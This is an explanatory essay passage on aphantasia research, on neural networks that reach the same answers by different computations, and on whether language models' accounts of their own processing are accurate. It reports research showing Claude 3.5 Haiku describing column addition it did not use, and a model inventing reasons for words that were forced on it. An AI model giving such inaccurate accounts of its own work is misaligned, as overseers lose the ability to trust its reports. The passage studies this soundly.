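A program trained on brain activity recorded while people were seeing images could also identify what they imagined if they had imagery, but not if they had aphantasia. Each half of the visual cortex normally handles the opposite side of the visual field, but in people with aphantasia the activity with information about the imagined stripes was on the same side as the stripes.

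Pearson, who worked on the study, told Matson that people with aphantasia "do seem to have images of a sort", but that these are too weak or distorted to become conscious. Scholz, Monzel and Liu (2025), in *Absence of shared representation in the visual cortex challenges unconscious imagery*, replied that the activity should not count as imagery because it does not resemble perception. The activity meets the first two conditions for unconscious imagery from the apple and banana example, since it is in the visual system and differs between the things imagined, but it does not meet the third, which is resemblance to perception.

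Blomkvist, in *Unconscious imagery in aphantasia?*, explains why the missing resemblance matters. Unconscious images are meant to explain how people with aphantasia succeed at visual tasks, and they could do so because they represent the same things as seeing, in the same format. If they differ from seeing in either respect, it is unclear how they would help or why anyone should call them images. Blomkvist thinks the question is still open because one study is not enough to refute a theory.

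Both sides accept that the activity contains information about the stripes and differs from the activity in people with imagery. So the experiment is evidence of a difference in processing, whichever side is right about the word "imagery". It is less clear that the information is visual. Phillips mentions an experiment in which blindfolded people heard or imagined different kinds of sounds, and their early visual cortex contained information about the sounds too.

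Other scans have given mixed results. *Dissociating voluntary mental imagery and mental simulation* (Speed, Geraerds and McRae, 2025) reviews a study in which Giulia Cabbai and colleagues played people sounds such as a flock of seagulls. When people with aphantasia tried to picture what they heard, the researchers could not decode the sounds from their primary visual cortex, but decoding was better than chance when they just listened. Cabbai and colleagues used their conclusion as the paper's title, *Sensory representations in primary visual cortex are not sufficient for subjective imagery*.

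Phillips also relies on a 2024 experiment in which researchers could identify the angle people were remembering from activity in their early visual cortex, whether their imagery was weak or strong. But *Working memory signals in early visual cortex* reports that only five participants had vividness scores below 32, so the experiment is limited evidence about aphantasia itself.

The cause of aphantasia may lie outside the visual cortex. Takamura, Delsanti and colleagues (2026), in *Congenital aphantasia reveals frontotemporal and cingulate structural alterations*, compared the brain structure of 18 people with aphantasia and 18 without. They found no reliable difference in the early visual cortex or the main visual pathways, but several in regions and connections further forward and towards the middle of the brain. They think these systems help to make images conscious. The journal's editors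 called the evidence incomplete and noted that it cannot show which explanation of aphantasia is correct.

### Four readings and what they predict

The table shows the results that each of four explanations of the difference between Ana and Ben most naturally predicts. "Spatial imagery only" is Phillips's view, and "faulty report" covers both an unusual use of words and mistaken introspection.

| Test | No imagery | Unconscious imagery | Spatial imagery only | Faulty report | Observed |
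|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined colours affect rivalry | No | Yes | No | Yes | Hardly, if at all |
| Imagined light affects pupils | No | Probably | No | Yes | No reliable effect |
| Slanted lines are harder to remember | No | Yes | Not necessarily | Yes | No significant effect |
| Larger rotations take longer | Not necessarily | Yes | Yes | Yes | Usually |
| Imagining resembles seeing in the visual cortex | No | Yes | Not necessarily | Yes | No, in Chang and colleagues' study |
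| People report good spatial imagery | No | No | Yes | Unclear | Yes |

Faulty report is the weakest explanation. Phillips adds an argument from his own case, since he considers himself aphantasic but has a good "mind's ear". He can notice that he experiences nothing visual like his imagined sounds. It would be odd if he understood questions about auditory imagery but misunderstood questions about visual imagery. About 30% of people with aphantasia report that only their visual imagery is missing, so many others can make the same comparison.

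The arguments for unconscious imagery are stronger. *Unconscious mental imagery* (Nanay, 2020) defines imagery as sensory brain activity that the senses do not directly trigger. Imagery in this sense need not be conscious, just as people can perceive a briefly flashed picture without knowing it. Nanay also points to stroke patients who ignore one side of the scenes they imagine, although the visual cortex for that side is still active. Some researchers doubt that perception is ever unconscious, and Nanay accepts that their doubts would apply to the stroke patients too.

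The missing effect on rivalry is a problem for this view. Monzel and colleagues cite evidence that unconscious imagery also affects which pattern wins, so people with unconscious imagery should not score close to 50%. Nanay has suggested that the unconscious images people with aphantasia form on purpose don't have this effect. Phillips objects that this suggestion has no independent support, because deliberate images do have the effect in everyone else.

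Another defence is that people with aphantasia could form images but don't bother when a task doesn't require them. This fits poorly with the pupil study, where they made more effort for four triangles than for one, and with the frightening stories, since people normally picture a story without deciding to.

Phillips's view explains more of the table than the others. Imagining red stripes, bright triangles or a shark attack depends on how things look, while rotating a shape or remembering an angle depends mostly on where its parts are. When a questionnaire asks separately about spatial imagery, people with aphantasia score at least as well as others, and in Keogh and Pearson's 2018 study they scored above average. Response times also give the view some support. In 2023, Liu and Bartolomeo asked people to imagine pairs of things and compare them, for example to say whether a beaver or a fox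 was longer. People with aphantasia were as accurate as others but slower on every kind of question except those about spatial relations.

His view also predicts that some people have the opposite condition, with vivid pictures but little sense of spatial layout. In a survey of 434 people by Liana Palermo and colleagues, 3.1% reported hardly any imagery of how things look, 3.5% reported hardly any spatial imagery, and only one person lacked both.

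But Phillips uses "spatial imagery" broadly, to include abstract outlines, imagined touch and imagined hand movements, and he says that much more work is needed to find out which of these forms people use. Until someone does that work, it will be hard to find a successful performance that his view could not explain. He also accepts that labels are the best explanation for the missing oblique effect. The four readings may therefore apply to different people or different tasks. Monzel and colleagues note that researchers on both sides of the dispute over unconscious imagery expect aphantasia to include several different conditions.

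### Dreams in colour and trust in reports

The reported colour of dreams is the best reason to doubt what people say about their own imagery. If Schwitzgebel is right that many people in the 1950s were wrong to say they dreamed without colour, then large numbers of sincere people can make the same mistake about a basic feature of their experience. People rate equally basic features of their imagery when they fill in the vividness questionnaire.

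People describe a dream from memory after waking, but Ben can try to picture a rising sun while he answers the question. He could still be mistaken, but his answer doesn't depend on remembering an earlier experience.

Independent evidence also supports people's reports that they have no images while awake. If those reports depended only on fashion or on how people understood the question, the people who gave them should have had the same pupil responses and rivalry scores as everyone else, but they did not. No comparable evidence shows whether the dreamers of the 1950s or those of the 1960s described their dreams correctly. Reports by people with aphantasia that they see images in their dreams also deserve less confidence than their reports of having none while awake, because the laboratory measures test only waking imagery.

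Even a well-supported report of having no mental images is incomplete. In a 2020 survey by Zeman's group, 30% of the people with the lowest possible vividness score said they had occasional brief flashes of imagery. The woman who had trouble only with the most precise memory trials was also poor at judging how well she had done. A person can correctly report having no images and still be unable to say how she reached an answer or whether it was a good one.

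## Neural networks that give the same answers by different computations

Psychologists have to infer people's strategies from errors, response times and fairly coarse brain scans. With a neural network, researchers can record every activation, change any one of them and run the calculation again. They can also train the same network a hundred times. This makes it much easier to find out whether two systems that give the same answers also compute them in the same way, although researchers still dispute what should count as "the same way".

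### The same answer, the same score and the same function

Two models may give the same output for one prompt, get the same score on a test, or compute the same function, meaning that they give the same output, or the same output probabilities, for every possible input. People often treat evidence for one kind of match as evidence for another.

A single shared answer, such as "Paris" for the capital of France, is very weak evidence, because almost any competent model would give it.

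Two models with equal test scores can also disagree on many of the questions. If each answers 84% of the questions correctly, they can agree on anywhere from 68% to 100% of the test. They agree on every question if they make the same mistakes, and on 68% if each gets a different 16% wrong.

Two models that compute the same function can reach their outputs by different steps. *Same behavior, different mechanism* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes two tiny networks of unreliable units that each take in one bit, a 0 or a 1, and output one bit two steps later. In one network, the bit passes along a chain in which each unit copies the unit before it. In the other, every unit computes whether an odd number of the other three are on. After two rounds, the output depends on the input bit three times and on every other starting bit twice, so the other bits cancel out. With the reliabilities He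 and colleagues chose, the output matches the input with the same probability in both networks, about 57.8%. Trials that only set the input and read the output two steps later could not tell the networks apart, however many were run. In Pylyshyn's terms, the networks are weakly but not strongly equivalent.

### Runs, checkpoints and instances

The "two models" in a comparison may be two training runs with different seeds, two checkpoints of one run, or two instances of one model. Runs and checkpoints have different weights, although a later checkpoint developed from an earlier one. Instances share the same weights, so they can differ only because of their conversations, random word choice, and small numerical effects.

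The random choice of words can change a model's score by a surprising amount. *Evaluation is All You Need* (2025) reports tests of several language models with 16 sampling seeds, which fix the choice of words and have nothing to do with training. Scores varied much more between seeds than between runs with the same seed, and with some seeds a small model matched or beat a larger one. A gap in scores between two instances therefore doesn't indicate that they use different methods.

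Answers can vary even when a model always picks its most probable next word. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) tested four models with 7 to 12 billion weights on harmful requests, repeating each request several times. When the models always picked the most probable word, 5% to 12% of the requests were refused on some runs but not on others. Part of that variation came from a second model that judged whether each answer was a refusal.

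Because computers round their results, the order of additions can slightly change a sum. On most computers, adding 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 from left to right gives 0.6000000000000001, while adding the last two first gives 0.6. Such differences can change which of two almost equally probable words a model picks, and they can build up during training. Ootani (2026), in *Grokking Is Conditional and Fragile*, trained a small transformer (the kind of network behind current language models), with only about 12,000 weights, to do arithmetic with remainders. Ootani kept the seed fixed and changed only the number of processor threads, which changes the order of the additions. In 49 of 300 cases, this changed whether the network learned the general rule. Switching from an ordinary processor to a graphics processor did the same in 19 of 100 cases. The same seed therefore does not guarantee the same model,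 although the average success rate did not detectably change.

The more interesting question is whether instances with the same weights use different procedures for different prompts, as a person may add 47 and 38 in columns but know 50 + 50 by heart.

### A hundred models and a swapped sentence

In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together* (2019), McCoy, Min and Linzen gave the best-known demonstration that models with equal scores can compute different functions. They trained BERT, an early language model, 100 times to judge whether one sentence follows from another, starting from the same copy each time. The runs differed only in the order of the training examples and in the starting weights of a small final layer that outputs the judgment.

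On ordinary test sentences, all 100 models scored between 83.6% and 84.8%. On average, any two models gave the same answer on 93.1% of the sentences. All 100 were right on 6,526 of the 9,815 items, and all 100 were wrong on 526.

McCoy and colleagues then tested the models on sentence pairs for which a particular shortcut fails. "The doctor visited the lawyer" does not imply "The lawyer visited the doctor", but the two sentences contain the same words. A model that predicts implication whenever the first sentence contains all the words of the second will get every such pair wrong. The models' accuracy on these swapped pairs ranged from 0% to 66.2%, while guessing would give 50%.

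The ordinary test could not reveal this because the shortcut usually works on its items. Systems that worked differently therefore gave the same answers, as with the question about the colour of Ben's cup. The swapped sentences were discriminating questions because those systems answered them differently.

The difference in behaviour also shows up in the weights. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes a 2022 study by Juneja and colleagues of which of the 100 models can be joined by a path of weight settings that all perform well. The models fell into two groups with no such path between them. These groups essentially matched the split in behaviour between models that use grammar and handle the misleading sentences fairly well, and models that treat a sentence as little more than a bag of words and fail badly.

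"Fairly well" is generous, because the best model got only 55% right on the whole category of sentences that share words in a misleading way. The evidence shows that the models relied on word overlap to very different degrees, but not that any had mastered the grammar.

### Underspecification

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, argued that the BERT result is one case of a general problem. They call a training procedure underspecified if it can return many different models that do equally well on new data of the same kind as the training data. The procedure selects for good performance on such data, so it cannot select for models that also do well on other kinds of data. Which model it returns may depend on the random seed.

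Underspecification differs from the more familiar problem of misleading training data. If surgeons have drawn ink marks around the cancerous spots in a set of skin photographs, a network will do best on that set by relying on the ink, and every training run should produce a network that does so. When a training procedure is underspecified, runs with equal scores produce networks that reach their answers in different ways, some of which may be harmless.

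D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of a standard image classifier on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, changing only the random seed. The copies averaged 75.9% correct, and their scores typically differed from that average by a tenth of a percentage point. On heavily pixelated versions of the photographs, the average fell to 19.7% and the typical deviation rose to 2.4 points. A copy's score on the original photographs was a poor predictor of its score on the pixelated ones.

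| Classifier and test | Average correct | Typical deviation between copies | Photographs on which two copies disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 standard copies, ImageNet | 75.9% | 0.1 points | 16.0% |
| 50 standard copies, objects in unusual settings | 25.9% | 0.2 points | 50.9% |
| 30 larger copies, ImageNet | 86.2% | 0.1 points | 6.4% |
| 30 larger copies, objects in unusual settings | 52.0% | 0.5 points | 25.3% |

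In the second row, the copies' scores were almost identical, yet two copies gave different labels to half the photographs. Some of that disagreement is unsurprising, because the copies were usually wrong and each photograph has many possible wrong labels. Copies of the larger classifier, which was trained on far more images, disagreed less but still gave different labels to a quarter of the unusual photographs.

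D'Amour and colleagues found the same thing in a medical system. They trained ten copies of a network that detects diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina. Two of the copies were nearly identical in how well their confidence matched how often they were right on the four camera types used in training, but they clearly differed on a fifth type. The fifth-camera test had only 287 photographs, against 3,712 in the standard test, but chance did not easily explain why the ten copies varied more on it.

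Training many copies of a network from different random seeds and keeping the best may not solve the problem. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026) tests this for a strict kind of reliability, a mathematical proof that no change to an image below a certain size will alter the answer. For handwritten digits, the seeds that did best on one set of test images also did best on a second, with a correlation of at least 0.966. For images of frost on Mars, the correlation fell as low as 0.311, so a seed that does well on one set of these images may well do so only on that set.

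### Adding 5 and 9 on a clock

The BERT models and the image classifiers gave different answers to unusual inputs, so they computed different functions. Researchers can study networks that agree on every input by using clock arithmetic, in which 5 + 9 = 2 because five hours after nine o'clock is two o'clock. A 12-hour clock has only 144 possible sums of two numbers, so researchers can check them all.

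Each number on the clock face is 30° further round than the last, so 5 is at 150° and 9 is at 270°. One method, which researchers call Clock, adds these angles to get 420°, which is one full turn plus 60°, the position of 2.

The other method, Pizza, treats each number as an arrow of length 1 from the centre of the clock to the number. It adds the arrows by placing the tail of one at the tip of the other. For 5 and 9, the result points at 210°, halfway between the two, and has length 1. Pizza then doubles this angle to get 420°, or 60°, which again gives 2. This works because the halfway direction is the average of the two angles, and twice the average is the sum.

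The length of the combined arrow depends on how far apart the two numbers are.

| Sum | Angle between the arrows | Length of combined arrow | Direction | Direction doubled | Pizza's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 + 5 | 0° | 2 | 150° | 300° | 10 |
| 5 + 7 | 60° | 1.73 | 180° | 360° | 12 |
| 5 + 9 | 120° | 1 | 210° | 60° | 2 |
| 5 + 10 | 150° | 0.52 | 225° | 90° | 3 |
| 5 + 11 | 180° | 0 | None | None | None |

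When the two numbers are opposite each other on the clock, such as 1 and 7 or 2 and 8, the arrows cancel and leave no direction to double. The six opposite pairs all have different answers, but Pizza reduces every pair to the same point at the centre of the clock. Clock doesn't have this weakness, since it handles 5 + 11 just as it handles 5 + 5. A network that uses Pizza should therefore be least confident when its inputs are nearly opposite, even if it still gets the answer right.

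### Clock and Pizza in trained networks

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, looked for these methods in networks trained to add on a clock with 59 numbers. Earlier researchers had found the Clock method in a small transformer. Zhong and colleagues trained the same design again, along with a version with attention disabled. Attention controls how much each position in a transformer's input contributes to the calculation at another position. It can multiply one input by another, which the Clock method requires to add angles. Without attention, the network is limited to simpler operations, which are enough for the Pizza method.

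Both networks learned to add correctly and placed the numbers around circles, but they differed in how strongly they favoured the right answer. If w is the angle between neighbouring numbers, Clock gives each candidate answer c a score of cos(w(a + b − c)), which is highest when c is the correct sum of a and b. Pizza multiplies this score by |cos(w(a − b)/2)|, which on the 12-hour clock is 0.5 for 5 + 9 and 0 for 5 + 11.

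Zhong and colleagues used this factor to tell the networks apart. They measured, on a scale from 0 to 1, how independent the right answer's score was of the distance between the inputs. The result was 0.17 for the network without attention and 0.85 for the one with attention. They also changed each of the two input arrows slightly and compared the effects, which should be the same if the method begins by adding the arrows. The effects were 99% similar in the network without attention and 33% similar in the other.

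A network using Pizza can still get every sum right because it runs several copies of the method at once. Each copy arranges the numbers around its circle in a different order, so two numbers that are nearly opposite on one circle may be closer on another. When Zhong and colleagues kept only one circle in the network without attention, its accuracy fell to 32.8%. With three circles it reached 91.4%, and with six it got every sum right. The network with attention needed only three circles to do the same.

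They then trained many more networks, turning attention up or down by degrees. Among networks that scored 100% and used circles, the method shifted fairly sharply from Pizza to Clock as attention increased, though some may have been hybrids. But clean circles appeared in only 34% of the successful single-layer networks and about 6% to 12% of those with two to four layers. Zhong and colleagues left the methods of the rest for later study.

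### The reply, and what counts as different

In *On the Geometry and Topology of Representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) argue that Clock and Pizza networks use the same method, and that Clock "does not occur naturally in practice". For two years, the pair had been the standard example of networks that learn different methods for one task.

Their argument depends on a model of the units just after attention, in which each unit adds two waves, one for each input: cos(θa + φ) + cos(θb + ψ). Here θa and θb are the angles of the two numbers, and φ and ψ are shifts that the network learns. If the two shifts are equal, the sum becomes (cos θa + cos θb) cos φ − (sin θa + sin θb) sin φ. The brackets contain the horizontal and vertical parts of the combined arrow, so a group of such units carries only the combined arrow, as in Pizza's first step.

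Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues downloaded the original Pizza and Clock networks and examined a group of these units in each. In both, the activations formed a flat disc of combined arrows, which accounted for more than 99% of the variation. They also trained hundreds of new networks with and without full attention. The learned shifts matched almost equally well in both designs, though a statistical test detected a small difference.

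However, the original measurements still show that the two networks differ in how much their scores depend on the distance between the inputs and in how they respond to changes in each arrow. This could happen if the networks start by combining the arrows in the same way and then process the result somewhat differently. In that case, the claim that one of them adds angles directly was wrong, but their computations would still differ.

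The reply also includes a network that receives the two arrows side by side and does not have to add them. Its units kept the arrows separate, so their activations formed a torus, the surface of a ring doughnut. Adding the two arrows turns this torus into the disc. For this reason, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues count all the networks as one family.

That is a reasonable way to classify them, but the disc loses information that the torus keeps. On a 12-hour clock, for example, 1 + 7 and 2 + 8 are separate points on the torus but both fall at the centre of the disc. Someone who wants to know which general idea the networks share can call them the same, but someone who wants to predict which sums will be hardest for them should call them different. Similarly, the column adder and the woman with the memorised table both look things up if one describes their methods coarsely enough.

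Other work also finds similarities between networks with different weights. Schiffman (2026), in *Transformers Converge to Invariant Algorithmic Cores*, extracts from each network a core, a small set of combinations of activations that is necessary and sufficient for a task. In networks trained separately to predict a simple random process, the cores lay in almost entirely unrelated directions among the activations but had matching mathematical properties. Comparing the networks unit by unit would not have revealed this similarity.

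### Counting the parts that carry an answer

Another way to compare networks is to count how many parts are enough to carry the answer. He and colleagues did this for 30 small recurrent networks, which read their input one item at a time and keep a running state in six units. All 30 networks correctly determined whether any string of six bits contained an odd or even number of 1s.

The researchers copied activations from one run of a network to another to find the parts that carry the running answer. Suppose a network has read 101, which contains two 1s, and will next read 010, so the correct answer is "odd". In a separate run, the same network reads 100, which contains one 1. The researchers copy the activations of a few units from the second run into the first, which then continues with 010. If the network now outputs "even", those units carried the information about what it had read so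 far.

He and colleagues looked for the smallest set of units for which this worked more than 90% of the time. Ten of the networks needed two units, nineteen needed three, and one needed four, even though all of them had perfect scores.

The researchers ran a similar experiment on six language models of the same size and general design as GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019. One was GPT-2 itself, and the other five shared a training recipe and differed only in their seeds. The models had to complete sentences about two people. In one, Mary and John go to a shop and John gives someone a drink, so the sentence should end with "Mary", the name mentioned only once. The parts they copied were attention heads, the separate units of attention within each layer. The table gives the share of trials in which copying heads from a run where the other name was the answer made the model switch its preference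 to that name.

| Model | Correct completions | Best pair of heads | Best three heads | Layers of the smallest set above 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 99.6% | 46.6% | 90.5% | 7, 8, 8 |
| Seed 21 | 99.2% | 96.3% | 99.7% | 8, 10 |
| Seed 49 | 98.9% | 90.7% | 99.2% | 8, 10 |
| Seed 81 | 99.7% | 97.5% | 99.9% | 8, 10 |
| Seed 343 | 99.5% | 90.5% | 99.0% | 8, 10 |
| Seed 777 | 99.8% | 95.6% | 99.7% | 8, 9 |

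At the 90% standard, GPT-2 needs three heads and each of the other models needs two. At 95%, GPT-2 needs four heads, the models with seeds 49 and 343 need three, and the other three models still need two.

The five seeds are probably more similar than they look in a list of heads. Each has a different pair, such as head 4 of layer 8 with head 10 of layer 10, or head 0 of layer 8 with head 7 of layer 10. But the numbering of heads within a layer is arbitrary, like the order of the two units in the network that computed distances, so only the layers can be compared directly. Four of the five pairs lie in the same two layers. Some seeds need two heads to meet the 95% standard and others need three, but this is a difference of degree, since the pairs' success rates ranged from 90.5% to 97.5%. GPT-2 differs much more clearly, but it was also trained differently.

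Schiffman also finds common structure in how models do this sentence-completion task. Six models pass the computation through small cores at two places, and the mathematical operation linking them carries over from one family of models to another. Different heads may therefore perform much the same computation.

Larger models show clearer differences in the number of heads. He and colleagues tested three Qwen2.5 models on naming the capitals of countries, which all three did with at least 99.9% accuracy. The model with 1.5 billion weights needed exactly two heads, while the models with 0.5 billion and 3 billion each needed exactly three. These counts describe how widely the answer is spread at the last word of the prompt, not how the models looked up the capital.

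### The same model at different stages of training

A circuit can also change within one training run while performance stays much the same. He and colleagues followed one of the GPT-2-type models through the last 250,000 of its 400,000 training steps. The number of heads it needed to meet the 95% standard went from two to three and back to two, while its accuracy stayed between 97.3% and 99.2%. The count changed because the best pair of heads fell below 95% and later rose above it again, which does not necessarily mean the model replaced one method with another.

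Schiffman describes a more orderly change in networks that learn clock arithmetic. A compact core appears when the network begins to handle sums it hasn't seen. With further training, the core grows as the network spreads the same computation over many equivalent copies. Someone who compared an early checkpoint with a late one might see two different circuits, although both use the same method and the later one contains more copies of it.

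Models trained from different seeds can grow both more and less alike during training. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, compared such models' next-word probabilities. At first the models gave all words about the same probability. Their predictions then quickly became more similar, quickly grew apart and, except in the smaller models, slowly came together again. This last stage was faster in larger models. The models agreed more on common words and grammatical words such as "the" than on rare words and content words.

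A network's starting weights can determine which of several possible circuits it learns. *Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks* (2026) describes a three-layer transformer that could learn any of three circuits, each able to complete a pattern that appeared earlier in the input. To find out which one it had learned, the researchers rebuilt the trained network three times, keeping a different circuit each time, and checked which version predicted best. They had restricted training so that only these circuits could form, so the experiment shows how one circuit can form instead of another, but not how often this happens in ordinary models.

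In *Embryology of a Language Model*, Wang, Baker and colleagues (2025) trained a small language model of 3 million weights from four random seeds. They mapped how its attention heads contributed to predicting different kinds of text, such as the ends of words, numbers and repeated phrases. The maps developed in very similar ways in all four runs, with some differences in detail. These maps show the large-scale arrangement, so two models could have the same map even if their individual heads differ.

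These results are a problem for researchers who study only one trained model. *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability* (2026) gives the example of a model trained on data about a disease. A circuit found in that model should not count as an explanation of the disease unless the same circuit appears when the model is retrained from different starting weights.

### Different routes through one model

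Instances of one model have the same circuits, but different prompts might still use different ones. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) tested this with a copying task in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*. If a prompt contains A B C D and later A B C, the model should predict D next. The researchers made sequences from words or word parts in four frequency bands, from common to rare in the training data, and added a mixed control. They used five models from the Pythia family, with 70 million to 1.4 billion weights.

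An automatic search ran three times for each model and each kind of sequence, removing connections that made little difference to the output until only a small circuit was left. The 75 resulting circuits looked specialised. Circuits for common and rare items contained different connections, and the ones for rare items were larger.

The apparent specialisation disappeared, however, when the researchers ran each circuit on the other kinds of sequence. Connections found only with rare items also helped with common ones, and vice versa. In every model but the smallest, a core shared by most circuits recovered at least 99% of their performance. Activations from one frequency band could also replace those from another without disrupting the computation. Bayat Makou and colleagues call this phantom specialisation.

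The different circuits seem to have come largely from the search. A large model usually has several connections that can do the same job, so a search that keeps only a few has to drop some of them, and a slight change in the input can alter which ones. Even repeated searches with the same kind of sequence gave different circuits.

To check that their tests could detect a difference, the researchers also trained small transformers with two routes to an answer. The networks learned to copy from the prompt when given one cue, and to ignore the prompt and answer from memory when given another. In six of these networks, disabling parts directly confirmed that the two rules relied on different components. The same search and tests then detected a difference both in the circuits and in what they did.

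This control shows that one set of weights can carry out different procedures, and that a few words in the prompt can determine which one it uses. The copying experiment suggests that switching from common to rare words is not enough to change the procedure, although it could have missed very small effects, or differences at a finer level than the connections between components.

It is less clear how often ordinary prompts lead a large model to use different computations. Bayat Makou and colleagues mention a 2026 study in which Franco and others traced a circuit for each prompt in the task with Mary and John, and found that the circuits fell into recurring families. The families may be different procedures, or they may be another case of several circuits for one computation. Running each family's circuit on the other families' prompts would help distinguish these possibilities.

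## What a language model's account of its own processing shows

*Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (Anthropic, March 2025) describes how the company's language model Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 without writing out any steps. The model uses two paths at once. One estimates the size of the answer, here about 92. The other finds only the last digit, using a memorised table in which a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5. The closest number to 92 that ends in 5 is 95, so the model answers 95.

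When the researchers asked the model how it got the answer, it replied that it had added the ones to make 15, carried the 1 and then added the tens. This is the column method that schools teach, but when the researchers traced how the model produced the 95 in the same conversation, they found the two paths again.

An intervention in another prompt supports this. The model had to add 36 to 1959 to complete a journal's year of publication. When the researchers replaced the activations for "6 plus 9" with those for "9 plus 9", the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998. Anthropic acknowledges that its method captures only a fraction of the model's computation, so the model might also do some carrying that the researchers couldn't see. But the model's reply left out the two paths they did find.

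A person who really adds in columns would give the same reply as the model, so the reply has a likelihood ratio close to 1 and can't show which method produced the answer.

### An argument about borrowed words

Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain arithmetic by imitating explanations that people wrote, but had to learn to do arithmetic in its head without any such guide. This suggestion generalises to an argument with three premises:

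1. Language models learn words for inner processes from human text.
2. People fitted those words to human processes.
3. Ordinary training does not reward a model for matching the words to its own computation.

Models that compute differently may give the same account of how they reached an answer. For example, a model that adds in columns and a model that uses two paths may have learned from the same textbooks, so both may say that they carried the 1.

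People also learn such words from others, but Ben could at least attach the word "picture" to his own case. When a model learns to predict the next word of a textbook, training rewards it for reproducing what the author wrote, whatever goes on inside the model.

Developers also train models on how to describe themselves, so a model's words about itself don't come only from human text. A model may correctly call itself a transformer only because its developers trained it to. Such training makes matching accounts even more likely, since different companies may train their models to give similar answers.

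It is less certain that people fitted their words to their own processes. In a 1977 paper, the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued that people are largely unaware of what produces most of their choices, and that their explanations are mostly confabulated or inferred afterwards. If so, a model that imitates human explanations has learned people's theories about their minds, including the mistakes.

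*Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (Morris, Carlson and colleagues, 2025) tested how well people can report what drives their choices. Participants made 100 choices between homes to rent, or between films, that differed on nine features. They then reported how much weight they had given to each feature, such as a home's size or the traffic nearby. The researchers estimated the actual weights from the choices and compared them with the reports. For individual participants, the correlation averaged 0.80 and 0.86 in two studies of homes and 0.57 in the study of films, where 1 would be a perfect match. Many participants had relied on a single feature, which is easy to report, but excluding them lowered the averages only to 0.75, 0.82 and 0.52.

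Other people who saw all of a participant's choices were less accurate about the weights than the participant was. This suggests that participants did more than infer their weights from their choices, so Nisbett and Wilson's claim seems too broad for this kind of choice. But participants were much less accurate about the rule they had used to combine the weights, such as considering only the most important feature.

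The premise about training correctly describes what ordinary training rewards, but a model can also develop an unrewarded ability as a by-product of learning something else. To find out whether accurate self-description develops this way, researchers need to be able to tell when an accurate account is right only by luck.

### Four criteria for introspection

Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, proposes that a model shows introspective awareness if its description of its internal state meets four criteria:

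1. **Accuracy.** The description is true.
2. **Grounding.** The description depends causally on the state, so a different state would have led to a different description. A model that calls itself a transformer only because of its training fails this test.
3. **Internality.** The influence of the state on the description does not pass through the model's own written output. A model fails if it works out that it is preoccupied with the sea by noticing how often it has mentioned the sea.
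4. **Metacognitive representation.** The model represents the fact that it is in the state before or while it reports it. Suppose an experimenter stimulates the activations for "love" and the model completes "I am thinking about" with "love". The model may only have had a tendency to produce that word, without any representation of itself as thinking about love.

Claude 3.5 Haiku's account of carrying the 1 fails the accuracy criterion. The same account would be accurate if it came from a model that did add in columns, but it would fail the grounding criterion if that model would have said the same thing whatever method it had used. None of the criteria concerns experience, and Lindsey leaves open whether models have any.

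### Injecting a concept

To test grounding, a researcher has to change a model's internal state and see whether its report changes too. Lindsey does this by concept injection:

1. The researcher asks the model to talk about a word, such as "bread", and records its activations just before it replies. Subtracting the average activations for many other words leaves a pattern that represents bread.
2. The researcher tells the model that someone may inject thoughts into its activations, and asks whether it detects one and what it is about.
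3. On some trials, the researcher adds the bread pattern to the activations in one layer while the model processes the question and answers it. On control trials, the researcher adds nothing.
4. A second model grades the answers. An answer counts as a success only if it is coherent, reports an injected thought, names the right concept, and reports the detection before it mentions the concept.

The order in step 4 matters because a model that had already written "bread" could infer the injection from its own text. The yes-or-no question is meant to test for metacognitive representation, since a tendency to say "bread" would not by itself produce a "yes". Lindsey regards this as only indirect evidence.

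Claude Opus 4.1, a model from 2025, succeeded in about 20% of trials when Lindsey injected at the best layer, about two-thirds of the way through the model, and at a suitable strength. It gave no false alarms in 100 control trials, so its true false-alarm rate is probably below 3%. A successful report is therefore probably at least six or seven times as likely with an injection as without one. A failure is much weaker evidence about whether there was an injection, because it happens in about 80% of trials with one and nearly all trials without one, a ratio of about 0.8.

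Lindsey also checked some simpler explanations. The injections did not make the model answer "yes" more often to unrelated questions whose correct answer was "no". To test whether the model reported injections only as a way to bring up the concept, Lindsey used a prompt that invited it to discuss any concept if it detected nothing. The model still succeeded in 18% of trials.

Many failures included more than a simple denial. After an injection of "ocean", the model replied that it detected no injected thought and added that the ocean remained calm. Even successful answers often included details nobody could check, such as the claim that the thought felt "overly intense".

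In another experiment, Lindsey forced the model to reply to a sentence with an unrelated word, such as "bread", and then asked whether it had meant to say it. The model usually said the word was an accident. But when Lindsey added the activation pattern for "bread" before the forced reply, the model tended to say it had meant the word and give a reason. Its answer about intent therefore depended on its earlier activations, but the reason was made up.

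### Detecting a change without identifying it

Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, repeated the injection experiment with 821 concepts on two of the largest openly available models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. In the most sensitive layer, Qwen reported an injection in 54% of its coherent replies and Llama in 32%. Neither gave a false alarm in the control trials (30 for Qwen and 50 for Llama). But neither model named the concept correctly in more than 14% of replies, even in the best layer for naming it.

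Three-quarters of Qwen's 4,733 wrong guesses were "apple", which was also Llama's most common wrong guess. The models tended to guess common, concrete and pleasant things, whatever concept the researchers had injected. If the models had partial access to that concept, their wrong guesses should have been related to it, as "river" is to "ocean".

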